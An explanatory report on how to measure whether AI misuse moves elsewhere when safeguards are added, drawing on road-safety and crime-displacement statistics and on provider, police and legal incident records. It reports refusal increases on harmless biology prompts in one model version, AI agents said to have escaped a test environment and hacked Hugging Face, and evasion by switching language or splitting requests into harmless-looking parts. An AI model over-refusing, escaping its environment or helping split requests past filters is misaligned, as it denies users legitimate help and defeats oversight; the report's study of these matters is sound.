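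The case for safeguards in cybersecurity, as AISI argues, is that the lag gives defenders time to prepare. How much this helps depends on how they use that time.

Suppose a new hacking ability would cause 100 units of harm in its first month if attackers had it immediately. Suppose also that defenders' repairs cut the monthly harm by 10 per cent each month from when the ability first appears, even if attackers don't have it yet. With no delay, the harm would eventually total 1,000 units. The table shows the total if safeguards on closed models keep the ability from attackers until an open-weight model catches up.

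| Delay | What defenders do during it | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | — | 1,000 |
| 3 months | Repair at full speed | 729 |
| 6 months | Repair at full speed | 531 |
| 6 months | Repair at half speed, because the restrictions slow them too | 735 |
| 6 months | Nothing | 1,000 |

In this example, if restrictions halve the speed of repairs, a six-month delay is worth no more than a three-month one. If defenders do nothing during the delay, it only postpones the harm. Saxe and those who favour restrictions therefore disagree partly about how much the restrictions slow legitimate security work.

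They also disagree about how fast defenders can move. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, thinks a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, who opposes the open release of dangerous capabilities, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't.

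A delay can avert more harm when defenders are slow. If repairs reduced the harm by only 2 per cent a month, a six-month delay would avert 11 per cent of the total harm, compared with 47 per cent in the example. But the total would be five times as large, so the delay would avert 571 units of harm instead of 469.

Events in 2026 provided a partial test. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, some commentators warned of disaster if criminals got a model with its hacking abilities. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) judged that the open-weight GLM-5.3 later reached that level. More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, he saw little public evidence of new harm and concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos had been open-weight from the start.

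That conclusion doesn't follow, because defenders had several months to find and repair flaws before GLM-5.3 came out, and an open release in April would have denied them that time. The weeks after GLM-5.3 may have been quiet because the danger was exaggerated or because the delay gave defenders enough time to make repairs.

After a wave of critical flaws came to light in widely used software later in October, Lambert still largely held to his view but became nervous about it, and thought "fine" might understate the turbulence ahead. The wave doesn't settle the dispute either, because a rise in disclosures can mean that defenders are finding and reporting more flaws.

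Repairs also have to reach the people who use the software. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) tested GLM-5.3 and found that it could cheaply do serious offensive work against flaws whose repairs had not yet reached users. Defenders will lose part of the delay's benefit if they use it to write repairs but distribute them slowly.

Safeguards on closed services can do little more to delay fraud and sexual deepfakes, because the open-weight models people need for them are already available. So these safeguards help only to the extent that blocked users don't switch, and even the Civitai case didn't measure how many switched.

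## How can displacement be measured?

After a company introduces a safeguard, misuse will rise in some channels for unrelated reasons, so an evaluator who checks enough channels will find a rise that looks like displacement. The evaluator therefore has to decide in advance where blocked users are likely to go and what evidence would show that they went there.

### Planning before the safeguard starts

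Austroads sets out five steps for detecting crash migration, and they apply well to AI misuse. Suppose a company plans a filter that blocks requests in Portuguese for help defrauding people in Brazil.

1. Consider the type of treatment. PIARC lists turn bans, bridge closures and new lanes among the treatments that may send traffic elsewhere. The filter resembles a turn ban, because the people it stops still want to get where they were going.
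2. Identify the mechanisms. Fraudsters could make the same request in Spanish and translate the answer, split it into harmless-looking parts, or use another model.
3. Establish the context. The evaluator finds out which of these alternatives work, how hard they are to use, and whether anything else will change at the same time, such as the release of a new model.
4. Estimate how far the effect could reach. The result is a list of neighbouring channels, with the easiest to switch to at the top.
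5. Design the study. The evaluator chooses comparison channels, fixes the outcome and the period, and plans to estimate the effects on the treated and neighbouring channels together.

For the second step, Shu and Wei suggest asking whether a rule has defeated the person's aim, displaced it or made it harder to detect, not just whether it stops the behaviour it targets. The aim here is to take money from Brazilians, so the list of neighbours should include other kinds of fraud as well as other ways to get a scam letter.

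The London traffic study is a good model for the fourth step. The analysis plan in *Road Traffic Injuries and LTNs*, by Furlong, Armstrong and colleagues, defined a boundary road as the nearest road outside a scheme that could in principle take diverted traffic. This was usually a main road, but they chose a minor road if it was closer and drivers could plausibly use it. If the nearest road was one-way, they could add a second road for traffic in the other direction. Because they wrote these rules down first, they could not later choose roads that gave the result they preferred.

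The plan also names two main outcomes from the eight the researchers intended to examine: all injuries, and deaths or serious injuries. If a treatment has no effect and an evaluator tests eight unrelated outcomes at the usual 5 per cent level, there is a 34 per cent chance that at least one will look significant. For the filter, a suitable main outcome would be the number of accounts that obtain usable help with fraud each month, not the number of refusals.

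PIARC recommends evaluating a road treatment with three to five years of data from before it and at least three years from after it, excluding the construction period. AI companies seldom have a stable period that long, so they may have to use weekly counts from many channels instead of a long record from a few, leaving out any spike that prompted the safeguard.

A plan can also record what the study probably won't be able to show. Furlong and colleagues expected too few injuries for a robust analysis of the streets where councils had removed a scheme, so they planned to report only on all injuries combined for those streets, because that measure had the most data. The analysis later showed injuries returning to their earlier level, and this result is more convincing because the researchers had chosen the analysis before seeing the results.

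### Why neighbours can't serve as the comparison

To estimate what would have happened without the filter, the evaluator needs channels that the filter does not affect. Neighbouring channels are tempting because they resemble the filtered one. *Bayesian shrinkage priors for penalized synthetic control estimators* (2025) notes that researchers commonly use neighbouring areas for this reason, even though a policy may affect those areas too.

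The usual method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison channel from the change in the treated one. *Causal Identification under Interference* (2026) describes a 2024 result by Butts for cases where the treatment also affects the comparison group. The method then gives the total effect on the treated group minus the average effect on the comparison group, provided that both groups would have followed the same trend without the treatment.

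Suppose the filter cuts the number of accounts that get help with fraud in Portuguese from 400 to 240, and 50 of the blocked users switch to Spanish, where the number rises from 300 to 350. An evaluator who uses Spanish as the comparison will calculate −160 − 50 = −210 and report that the filter stopped 210 users. The true net fall is 110, because the 50 users who switched should be subtracted from the fall of 160, not added to it.

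*Difference-in-Differences under Local Dependence on Networks* (2026) warns that the error can also reverse the sign of the result. If the filter reduced the Portuguese figure by 40 and, through a diffusion of benefits, the Spanish figure by 60, the calculation would be −40 + 60 = +20. The filter would seem to have increased misuse when it had prevented 100 cases.

*Bayesian shrinkage priors* points out that synthetic controls have the same weakness. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro built theirs from other sections of the forums they studied. If people who arrived from MrDeepfakes also posted in those sections, the study would have underestimated the displacement.

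A better comparison for the filter might be fraud aimed at people in Japan. A gang that preys on Brazilians is unlikely to switch to Japanese victims within a few weeks, but a new model or a surge in use could affect both kinds of fraud. Blocked users are less likely to move to a more distant channel, but that channel is also less likely to follow the same trend. The evaluator can check whether the two channels follow the same trend by comparing them over the months before the filter starts.

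The comparison group should also be large, and PIARC suggests that it have more than ten times as many crashes as the treated sites. In London, the researchers had about 330 kilometres of boundary road and more than 19,000 kilometres of other roads outside the schemes, so a few crashes displaced beyond the boundary would hardly have changed the comparison.

Sometimes misusers could easily move to any channel similar enough to serve as a control. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) considers forecasts as an alternative to control groups. An evaluator could forecast each channel's misuse from its own past and compare the forecast with what happened. However, such a forecast can't account for unexpected events, such as the release of a much better open-weight model a week after the filter is introduced.

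### Estimating both effects together

The London researchers planned to estimate the effects inside the schemes and on the boundary roads in a single statistical model. In simplified form, it is

log(expected injuries) = usual level of the road + effect of the month + a × inside + b × boundary

The variable "inside" changes from 0 to 1 when a scheme opens around a street, and "boundary" does the same for a boundary road. The model compares each stretch of road with its own past, after allowing for the trend on other London roads, which can differ between main and minor roads and between Inner and Outer London. If a is −0.43, injuries inside the schemes are e^(−0.43), or 65 per cent, of what they would otherwise have been. b gives the corresponding change on boundary roads.

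An evaluator of the filter could use the same model, with a for the treated channel and b for its neighbours. Using separate values of b for near and distant neighbours would show whether displacement decreases as switching gets harder.

The effect of treating a site is hard to separate from the effect of treating its neighbours if almost all of those neighbours have been treated too. In 2014 New York lowered its default speed limit from 30 to 25 mph. Zhai, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *The Causal Effect of Citywide Speed Limit Reduction on Crash Risk*, estimated that fatal crashes fell by 62 per cent on the affected roads. In their model, nearly all of this reduction came from the lower limit on neighbouring roads rather than on the road itself.

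The data can't establish this surprising division. On average, 87 per cent of a site's neighbours had the lower limit, so few roads had only one of the two effects. The margin of error for the effect of a road's own limit runs from a fall in fatal crashes of about three-quarters to a fourfold increase. The study provides stronger evidence that fatal crashes fell overall than of how much each effect contributed. It found no significant change in crashes that caused injury or only damaged property.

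### The weighted displacement quotient

Crime researchers have a simpler measure that needs only six counts. Bowers and Johnson introduced the weighted displacement quotient in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects* (2003). Let A be the count in the treated channel, B the count in the neighbouring channel and C the count in the comparison channel, with 0 for the period before the treatment and 1 for the period after. The quotient is

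(B1/C1 − B0/C0) / (A1/C1 − A0/C0)

The top line measures how the neighbour changed relative to the comparison, and the bottom line does the same for the treated channel. In the filter example, A falls from 400 to 240 and B rises from 300 to 350. If C stays at 2,000, the quotient is

(0.175 − 0.150) / (0.120 − 0.200) = −0.31

The rise in Spanish therefore offsets about a third of the gain in Portuguese.

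If C instead grows from 2,000 to 2,200, the same counts for A and B give −0.10. Misuse in the comparison channel has grown by 10 per cent, so without the filter we would expect A to reach 440 and B to reach 330. The filter has prevented 200 cases in Portuguese and added 20 in Spanish. The other 30 extra Spanish cases would have happened anyway.

Cahill (2011), in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement*, explains how to read the result:

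| Quotient | Meaning when the treatment has worked |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | Diffusion of benefits, larger than the gain in the treated channel |
| Between 0 and 1 | Diffusion of benefits, smaller than that gain |
| Between −1 and 0 | Displacement that offsets part of the gain |
| Below −1 | Displacement that exceeds the gain |

The quotient's sign is misleading if the treatment has failed. Suppose C stays at 2,000 while A rises from 400 to 440 and B from 300 to 330. The numerator and denominator are then both positive, and the quotient is +0.75, which looks like a diffusion of benefits even though misuse has risen in both A and B. The evaluator should therefore check first that the denominator is negative. If it is negative but close to zero, the quotient can be very large in magnitude. If A had fallen only from 400 to 390, the same 50 extra cases in Spanish would have given −5.

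Chance variation in the comparison channel, C, also affects the quotient. Two counts of about 2,000 can easily differ by 60 through chance alone. A rise of 60 in C would change the quotient from −0.31 to about −0.24, and a fall of 60 would change it to about −0.40.

As Cahill stresses, the quotient is descriptive. Bowers and Johnson designed it to identify possible displacement or diffusion, not to give the absolute size of either. For the size, the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* gives the total net effect:

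(A0 × C1/C0 − A1) + (B0 × C1/C0 − B1)

This is the number of cases prevented across both channels. It is 110 if C stays at 2,000 and 180 if C grows to 2,200.

Cahill used the quotient to study crime around public housing that American cities were rebuilding. She drew two rings around each site, one from 0 to 1,000 feet and the other from 1,000 to 2,000 feet, and repeated the calculation for different periods. At two sites in Washington, D.C., the results consistently pointed to a diffusion of benefits. In Milwaukee they were mixed, and some pointed to displacement. Repeating the calculation shows whether a conclusion depends on one choice of area or period, but even consistent results can be wrong if the comparison group is poor.

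### When displacement spreads out

A rise is easier to detect in one channel than across many. If cases occur independently, the standard error of the difference between two counts is roughly the square root of their sum. For a rise from 300 to 350, the standard error is √650, or about 25, so the rise is about two standard errors, just at the usual threshold of significance. The true rise could plausibly be between 0 and 100, so displacement may have offset anywhere from none to more than half of the gain of 160.

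If the same 50 people spread themselves over ten channels that each had 300 cases, the total would rise from 3,000 to 3,050, with a standard error of √6,050, or about 78. That rise is about 0.6 standard errors, too small to distinguish from chance. In any single channel, the rise would be about 5 cases, or 0.2 standard errors. Yet the displacement quotient for the ten channels together would still be −0.31, because it is not adjusted for chance.

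At the same monthly rates, the evaluator would need before and after periods about ten times as long to detect the rise across the ten channels. A rise is also harder to detect when cases come in bursts. If each misuser produces ten cases, the standard error is about three times as large, and the evaluator could not distinguish even the rise of 50 in one channel from random variation. Counting accounts instead of requests reduces this problem.

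The size of the neighbouring area is therefore a compromise, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement* suggests using two areas, one smaller and one larger. An evaluator of the filter could use the easiest alternative as the main test and report results for the wider group of alternatives separately.

Another solution is to look for something that identifies the people or material that moved. An extra 5,000 models would have been hard to notice in a count of everything on Hugging Face, but file fingerprints showed that they had come from Civitai.

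### Introducing a safeguard in stages

Other designs can show more than a single before-and-after comparison. Each has its own blind spot.

| Design | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce the safeguard in stages | Rises in neighbouring channels that follow each start date | Movement before the start date, or to channels outside the study |
| Randomise groups of linked channels | The net effect within a group | Movement between groups |
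| Vary the share treated in each group | How displacement depends on the number of untreated alternatives | Movement to other companies, unless they share their counts |
| Follow blocked accounts | What each person does next | People who open new accounts or leave |
| Repeat a fixed set of tests | New coverage gaps and side effects | Whether anyone makes use of them |

A staged introduction gives the evaluator several start dates instead of one. If misuse rises among the neighbours after each date, an unrelated event is less likely to be the cause. Randomising the order prevents the company from always starting with whichever channel has just had a spike.

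Channels that don't have the safeguard yet may be a poor comparison group, because displaced users may already have moved to them. Tagawa (2026), in *Identification and Estimation of Staggered Difference-in-Differences with Network Spillovers*, addresses this problem by splitting the total effect into the effect of a unit's own treatment and the effect of other units' treatments.

For example, suppose the company adds a Portuguese filter in March and a Spanish filter in June. Without filters, there would be 100 Spanish cases a month. The Portuguese filter displaces 20 cases into Spanish, making 120, and the Spanish filter reduces the number to 60. The Spanish filter's own effect is −60, the Portuguese filter's effect on Spanish is +20, and the total effect on Spanish is −40. A company that compared only May with July would report a fall of 60 and miss that its earlier filter had caused 20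 of the 120 cases in May.

Tagawa's method requires researchers to decide, before analysing the outcomes, which units count as exposed to treatments elsewhere. He applied it to Community Health Centers, which opened in different American counties at different times. To estimate the total effect, he compared counties that received a centre with counties that never received one and were not yet within 75 miles of one. He estimated that the centres reduced mortality and that part of the reduction came from centres in other counties, which is a diffusion of benefits. If a treatment reaches further than the researcher assumes, some supposedly unexposed units will be exposed, and the comparison can fail.

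### Randomising groups and varying the share

A company could apply a filter to a random half of its accounts and compare misuse in the two halves, but this wouldn't measure the filter's net effect. A blocked user may open a second account that lands in the unfiltered half, which raises misuse there and makes the filter look more effective than it is.

A randomised saturation design addresses this problem in two stages. Researchers first divide the units into groups and randomly choose what share of each group to treat. They then randomly choose which units within each group to treat. *Selective Randomization Inference for Interference* (2026) cites work on such designs going back to 2008.

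Suppose the company treats each country as a group and gives the filter to none, half or all of the accounts there. The invented figures below show successful frauds per 1,000 accounts.

| Share of accounts with the filter | Accounts with the filter | Accounts without it | All accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | — | 10 | 10 |
| Half | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| All | 5 | — | 5 |

Fraud falls by half when every account has the filter, and the company needs this figure if it plans to introduce the filter everywhere. Comparing accounts within countries where half have the filter suggests a larger reduction of two-thirds, since filtered accounts there have 4 frauds per 1,000 and unfiltered accounts have 12. But unfiltered accounts have only 10 frauds per 1,000 in countries where nobody has the filter, so some fraud has moved from filtered to unfiltered accounts. The figure for countries where every account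 has the filter would still miss fraud by people who had gone to another company. If other companies shared their fraud counts by country, the evaluator could check whether those counts were higher where more accounts had the filter.

There may be only a few suitable groups, which makes ordinary statistical tests unreliable. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (Liu, Shaikh and Zhong, 2026) develops tests for this situation. They compare untreated units in groups at two levels of treatment, then swap the groups' labels in every possible way to see how often chance would produce a difference at least as large. With two groups at each level, there are only six arrangements, so even the most extreme result would arise by chance one time in six. With four groups at each level, there are 70 arrangements, and the probability falls to about 1.4 per cent.

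A version of the test can check whether displacement exceeds a limit the researcher sets in advance, which could be useful to a company willing to accept a little displacement. But rejecting the limit shows only that displacement exceeds it for at least one unit, not that the average displacement is above it.

Liu and colleagues applied their methods to an experiment in Malawi that offered cash to different proportions of schoolgirls in different areas. They compared girls who had not received an offer across areas and found no statistically significant evidence against the hypotheses they tested, including that the offers had no effect on these girls. Few areas shared the same proportion of offers, so the tests could have missed a modest effect.

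The method assumes that a treatment in one group has no effect on any other. Countries are imperfect groups for AI misuse because people can use VPNs and share advice on international forums. It would work better to put all of a company's models and languages that the same people use into one group, but that might leave only two or three groups.

Bogotá's streets could not be divided neatly into separate groups either, so Blattman and colleagues set three distance bands in advance: within 250 metres of a treated street, 250 to 500 metres away, and more than 500 metres away. They planned to test for displacement in the nearer bands and then use the unaffected streets as the comparison.

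Even with random assignment, the distance bands contain different kinds of street, because a street surrounded by hot spots will be close to a treated one in almost every possible draw, while an isolated street seldom will. Ordinary methods can then give biased estimates and make them look too precise. English may be a similar case in AI, because speakers of many languages can switch to it, so a safeguard in almost any language could affect misuse in English.

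### Following people across services

None of these counts shows what an individual does after a restriction. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) comes closer, because it uses records of individuals' browsing. Since 2023, 25 American states have introduced age-verification laws for pornography websites, and some prominent sites, including Pornhub, responded by blocking everyone in those states. The paper examines what happened to every 100 hours that people had spent on the leading sites.

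| What happened | Hours |
|---|---|
| Stayed on sites that never blocked access | 50 |
| Continued on blocked sites through a VPN | 30 |
| Moved from blocked sites to sites that never blocked access | 10 |
| Ended | 10 |

The blocks applied to 50 of the 100 hours. If a blocked site counted visitors by their apparent location, it would seem to have lost all 50 hours from these states. It actually lost 20, because the other 30 continued through VPNs, and only 10 hours disappeared from the leading sites altogether. Evading the restriction accounted for three times as many hours as moving to a different site. A study that measured only displacement would have missed evasion, the main reason the laws had so little effect.

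Search data suggest more displacement than browsing records do. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) found that three months after the laws passed, searches for the main site that complied had fallen by 51 per cent and searches for a site that did not comply had risen by 48 per cent. These figures do not show that nearly everyone switched sites, because the percentages are of different totals and someone who finds a new site may search for it several times without spending long on it. In the browsing records, time on the sites that never blocked access rose by only a fifth, from 50 hours to 60.

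An AI company can follow a blocked account on its own service to see whether the user changes language, rephrases the request or tries another model. Models sometimes answer a request that they would refuse on another occasion, so Kireyev's method provides a comparison group. To follow people to other companies, researchers would need volunteers to share their activity, as in a browsing panel. Few fraudsters would volunteer, so this approach is better for studying casual users than committed criminals.

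### Repeating the same tests

The evaluator can run the same test requests through every channel before and after each release. If misuse rises in a neighbouring channel, the evaluator can then compare the results to check whether the model's behaviour there has changed.

Repeated tests can detect changes in refusals between model versions. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave 141 biology prompts, five times each, to three successive versions of Claude Opus. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically. Version 4.7 refused 23 prompts that version 4.6 had mostly answered, and no prompts changed in the other direction. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all 23 going the same way would have been about one in four million.

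Of those 23 prompts, 21 were harmless and two were borderline. The tests showed no improvement in how well the model detected harmful requests, although the refusal rate alone might have suggested that it had become safer.

The evaluator should record how often the model refuses and, separately, how harmful its answers are when it doesn't. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared eight model releases using a scale on which refusals counted as the least harmful response. Claude models scored as less harmful partly because they refused more often. A model that refuses half of all requests and answers the rest dangerously could get the same average score as one that gives mildly unsuitable answers throughout, but the first model would be far more useful to someone who keeps trying to misuse it.

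A fixed set of tests also goes out of date as misusers find new methods. Testers can keep a core of old prompts to allow a fair comparison with the past, and add new ones at each release to cover recent methods.

### When it is acceptable to withhold a safeguard

The ethical objection to leaving dangerous road sites untreated for an experiment also applies to AI safeguards. In the invented trial, fraud fell from 10 to 5 cases per 1,000 accounts when every account had the filter. If those are monthly figures, withholding the filter from 100,000 accounts for a month would allow about 500 more frauds. The victims would not have agreed to take part, and most would never know about the experiment.

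A trial is easier to defend when the company doesn't know whether a safeguard works, or when the safeguard may harm legitimate users by refusing too much. The same is true when the company can't introduce the safeguard everywhere at once, since someone has to wait and a random order may be as fair as any other. The untreated group can keep its existing protection while the trial tests an addition to it. In Bogotá's patrol trial, streets outside the treatment group still received their usual patrols. The company should decide beforehand what evidence of harm would end the trial early.

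For biological weapons, even a small chance that one more attempt succeeds would outweigh what a company could learn by withholding a safeguard from some users. The company can still follow blocked accounts and repeat its tests at each release, because neither method requires it to do that.

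## Which records would show displacement, and how can they mislead?

All of these methods depend on counting misuse, and no existing record counts all of it. A provider (a company that runs an AI model as a service) can't see what people do after they leave its service. Nobody sees most of what people do with models they have downloaded. When recorded misuse falls, the harm may have fallen too, or it may have moved somewhere nobody is counting.

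### What a provider can see

A provider can count the requests its filters flag, separately for each model and language. This count measures attempts rather than harm, and it changes whenever the provider adjusts a filter. Anthropic adjusted its filters in 2026 after studying the accounts of hackers it had banned, so its counts from before and after that change are not directly comparable.

Banned accounts are the figure that outsiders see most often. Anthropic publishes a total every six months.

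| Period | Accounts banned |
|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million |

The last figure is almost eight times the one before. Misuse may have grown, but the rise could also reflect more users, more fake accounts or more effort put into detection. The stated grounds for bans have also widened. In August 2025 Anthropic named only breaches of its Usage Policy, but by January 2026 it also listed its terms of service and its rules on which countries it serves. It publishes neither the reasons for the bans nor the number of users, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate of fraud. A fall in bans can mislead too. Anthropic banned 37 per cent fewer accounts in early 2025 than in late 2024, so a safeguard introduced in January 2025 would have seemed to cut misuse by that much.

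Account records can also mislead because someone other than the owner may be using the account. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic describes hackers who stole a company's API key, the code that lets a customer's software connect to an AI model. They used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so their activity ran on the victim's account.

Reports like that one give far more detail than a total, but Anthropic says it publishes its most notable and novel cases, not typical misuse. It found no malicious hacking on Claude Fable or Mythos, which have extra safeguards against hacking. Those safeguards may have stopped hackers, driven them to other Claude models or made them harder to detect, and selected cases can't show which.

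Summaries of conversations can show what people wanted without identifying them. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) summarised the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned over a year for misuse related to hacking, and classified the techniques in each summary. Phishing, which uses deceptive messages to steal passwords or money, became 8.6 per cent less common between the first and second halves of the year. The law firm Mishcon de Reya takes this as a sign that attackers have moved on to more serious uses.

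It could also be displacement. People who only wanted phishing emails could easily switch to an older open-weight model, which would leave fewer of them in the sample. Mishcon de Reya itself warns that Anthropic sees only its own models and that skilled attackers may choose others to avoid being watched.

Anthropic also has a system called Clio, introduced in 2024, that summarises ordinary conversations and groups similar ones together. To protect privacy, it leaves out groups with too few users, so it could miss a few dozen fraudsters who had just switched to a new language.

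### What happens outside the service

For open-weight models, the most accessible record is the download count that Hugging Face shows for each model. One download may lead to thousands of harmful requests or to none, and the count leaves out copies that people pass on privately. A host's own records are more useful when they identify a file, as they did for the models deleted from Civitai, but they don't show what people made with it.

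Matias and Zhang (2026) point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that developers have difficulty observing incidents once a model's weights are public. They cite a University of Toronto experiment in which local AI models powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. Such a worm wouldn't need to send any requests to a provider. Matias and Zhang want incident reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including the businesses that host models and build products on them.

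Public incident databases cover every kind of model. But the AI Incident Database, for example, collects cases largely from news reports, so its count depends on what journalists find interesting. Databases also have no agreed definition of an incident, so one could count a fraud campaign with 1,000 victims once and another could count it 1,000 times.

Police records start from the harm, so in principle they include misuse of any model. They can also confirm what a provider suspects. For example, OpenAI banned scammers in Cambodia who posed as lawyers offering to recover money lost to earlier frauds, and the FBI had issued a public warning about the same scam. But for a romance scam called "Date Bait", OpenAI relied mainly on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT. Their messages suggested an income of thousands of dollars a day, which OpenAI couldn't verify.

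But a police complaint rarely shows which model wrote a message, and many victims never complain. Others may wrongly believe that they reported the crime. The fake lawyers had a website that imitated the FBI's internet crime centre, and visitors who clicked to file a complaint reached an impostor's account on Telegram, a messaging service.

Hotline reports have a narrower gap in that they can miss newly generated images. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearinghouse for reports of child sexual abuse. About 84 per cent came from software that compares uploaded files with known abuse images. The software won't match a newly generated image, although a separate classifier finds some new material. If offenders stopped uploading old images to Claude and began generating new ones at home, the number of reports would fall.

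Victim surveys such as the Crime Survey for England and Wales ask a sample of people about fraud, including fraud they didn't report to the police. Respondents rarely know whether an AI model was involved, let alone which one. A national survey is therefore better for checking whether total fraud fell than for tracing where it went, and it would miss a small change.

### When detection changes

Road researchers also work with incomplete records. Hauer and Hakkert's *Extent and some implications of incomplete accident reporting* reviewed 18 studies and roughly estimated that official statistics miss about 20 per cent of injuries that needed hospital treatment and perhaps 50 per cent of all injuries. The figures for deaths were accurate to about 5 per cent. Reporting also depended on the victim's age, whether the victim was driving, and the number of vehicles. A treatment that replaces one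 type of crash with another can therefore change the recorded total even if just as many people are hurt.

An evaluator can estimate the true number of incidents by dividing the recorded number by the share that gets recorded. Suppose the records contain 800 incidents and the share is between 75 and 85 per cent. The true number is between 941 and 1,067. If the records contain 300 and the share is between 25 and 35 per cent, the true number is between 857 and 1,200. The share is uncertain by ten percentage points in both cases, but the second range is almost three times as wide. Hauer and Hakkert found that the variance of a safety estimate is inversely proportional to the square of the share reported. If that share falls from 80 to 40 per cent, the variance quadruples and the margin of error doubles.

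A change in the share of cases detected is more misleading, because it can create a false trend. In the invented example of the Portuguese filter, detected cases in Spanish rose from 300 to 350. The same rise would appear without any displacement if there were 1,000 Spanish cases in both periods and the company detected 30 per cent of them before the filter and 35 per cent afterwards. This could easily happen, since a company that has just blocked one channel has good reason to look harder at neighbouring ones.

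Displacement can also look like success. In each row below, a company had 1,000 cases of misuse on its service before it added a new safeguard, and it recorded 300 of them.

| After the safeguard | True cases everywhere | Cases the company records |
|---|---|---|
| 400 misusers give up | 600 | 180 |
| 400 move to a downloaded model | 1,000 | 180 |
| Nobody moves, but misusers hide better and detection falls to 18% | 1,000 | 180 |

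These outcomes look the same in the company's own count. Adding another company's count helps only if both companies know how much misuse they miss. Suppose the 400 moved to a service that detects 10 per cent of misuse. That service would record 40 more cases, and the first company, which detects 30 per cent, would record 120 fewer. The combined count would fall by 80 even though nothing had been prevented. Dividing each change by the share detected corrects this, giving a fall of 400 at the first company (120 / 0.3) and a rise of 400 at the second (40 / 0.1).

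Misusers can change what gets recorded without changing services. Hauer observes in *The frequency-severity indeterminacy* that severe crashes are more likely to be reported, so reported crashes alone can't show whether crashes have become more frequent or more severe. Similarly, how openly a person asks may affect whether AI misuse is recorded. If fraudsters respond to a filter by splitting a request into harmless-looking parts, the number of recorded frauds may fall while the actual number stays the same.

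Guru and colleagues' study of hackers' accounts shows how hard this is to settle with real data. The share of accounts they rated as medium risk or higher rose from about 33 to 56 per cent between the first and second halves of the year, and they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The sample contained one riskier account for every two low-risk accounts in the first half, and about two and a half for every two in the second. For detection to explain the whole change, Anthropic's ability to find riskier accounts would have had to improve two and a half times as much as its ability to find low-risk ones. That is a large difference, so some of the rise is probably real. But the sample included only accounts with enough detail to classify, which could have exaggerated the change.

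A provider can estimate how much misuse it misses by comparing two separate ways of finding it. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company finds suspicious activity through its own tools and staff, through intelligence partners and from public sources. Suppose its tools find 300 accounts, its partners find 100, and 30 accounts are on both lists. The tools caught 30 per cent of the accounts the partners found, which suggests a total of about 1,000. If both methods mainly catch careless people, the tools catch a smaller share than that and the total is higher.

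### What companies tell each other

The main formal arrangement is an agreement that members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. The members are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that they have exchanged prompts that defeat safeguards and details of security flaws. The agreement also covers attempts to break into or tamper with models, and model abilities that could cause large-scale harm.

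The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement can help several companies close the same gap at once, which makes switching between them less useful. But it isn't designed to measure switching, and the kinds of information described don't include a regular count of misuse. The agreement focuses on biological weapons, advanced hacking and similar dangers, so it largely leaves out everyday fraud. Developers outside the Forum, such as xAI and DeepSeek, were not part of the exchange, though the Forum planned to try it with other companies. In May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to include governments.

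Companies also share findings about particular cases, as Anthropic did with the weapons developers. OpenAI has welcomed threat reports from Google and Anthropic. Companies can learn from these exchanges that one group uses two services, as with the influence operation that OpenAI and Anthropic both found, but not how many banned users switch to another service.

Government institutes such as AISI and CAISI mostly publish tests of models, which can reveal coverage gaps but not whether anyone uses them.

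### What the law requires

California has the most developed American reporting system. Under its 2025 law on frontier AI, known as SB 53, developers of the most powerful models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. According to the text on Counsel Stack, the reporting form asks for four things:

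- the date
- why the incident qualifies
- a short description
- whether it involved the company's internal use of a model

It doesn't ask whether the people responsible had been blocked elsewhere.

Members of the public can also report incidents through a confidential portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Nobody can obtain the reports through a public records request, and CalMatters (2025) notes that even legislators' copies may be redacted. Cal OES must produce an anonymised summary every year, the first of which is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

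New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Reports are due within only 72 hours, but the form described by IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, covers the same four items. Illinois has also passed a law that includes incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

These laws address catastrophic risk and have high reporting thresholds. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the breach did not meet its threshold. A fraudster switching from one chatbot to another would fall well below it.

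OpenAI notified the European Union about the breach. But *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research organisation GovAI, points out that EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires reports on content moderation, but Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only certain features of the Claude website.

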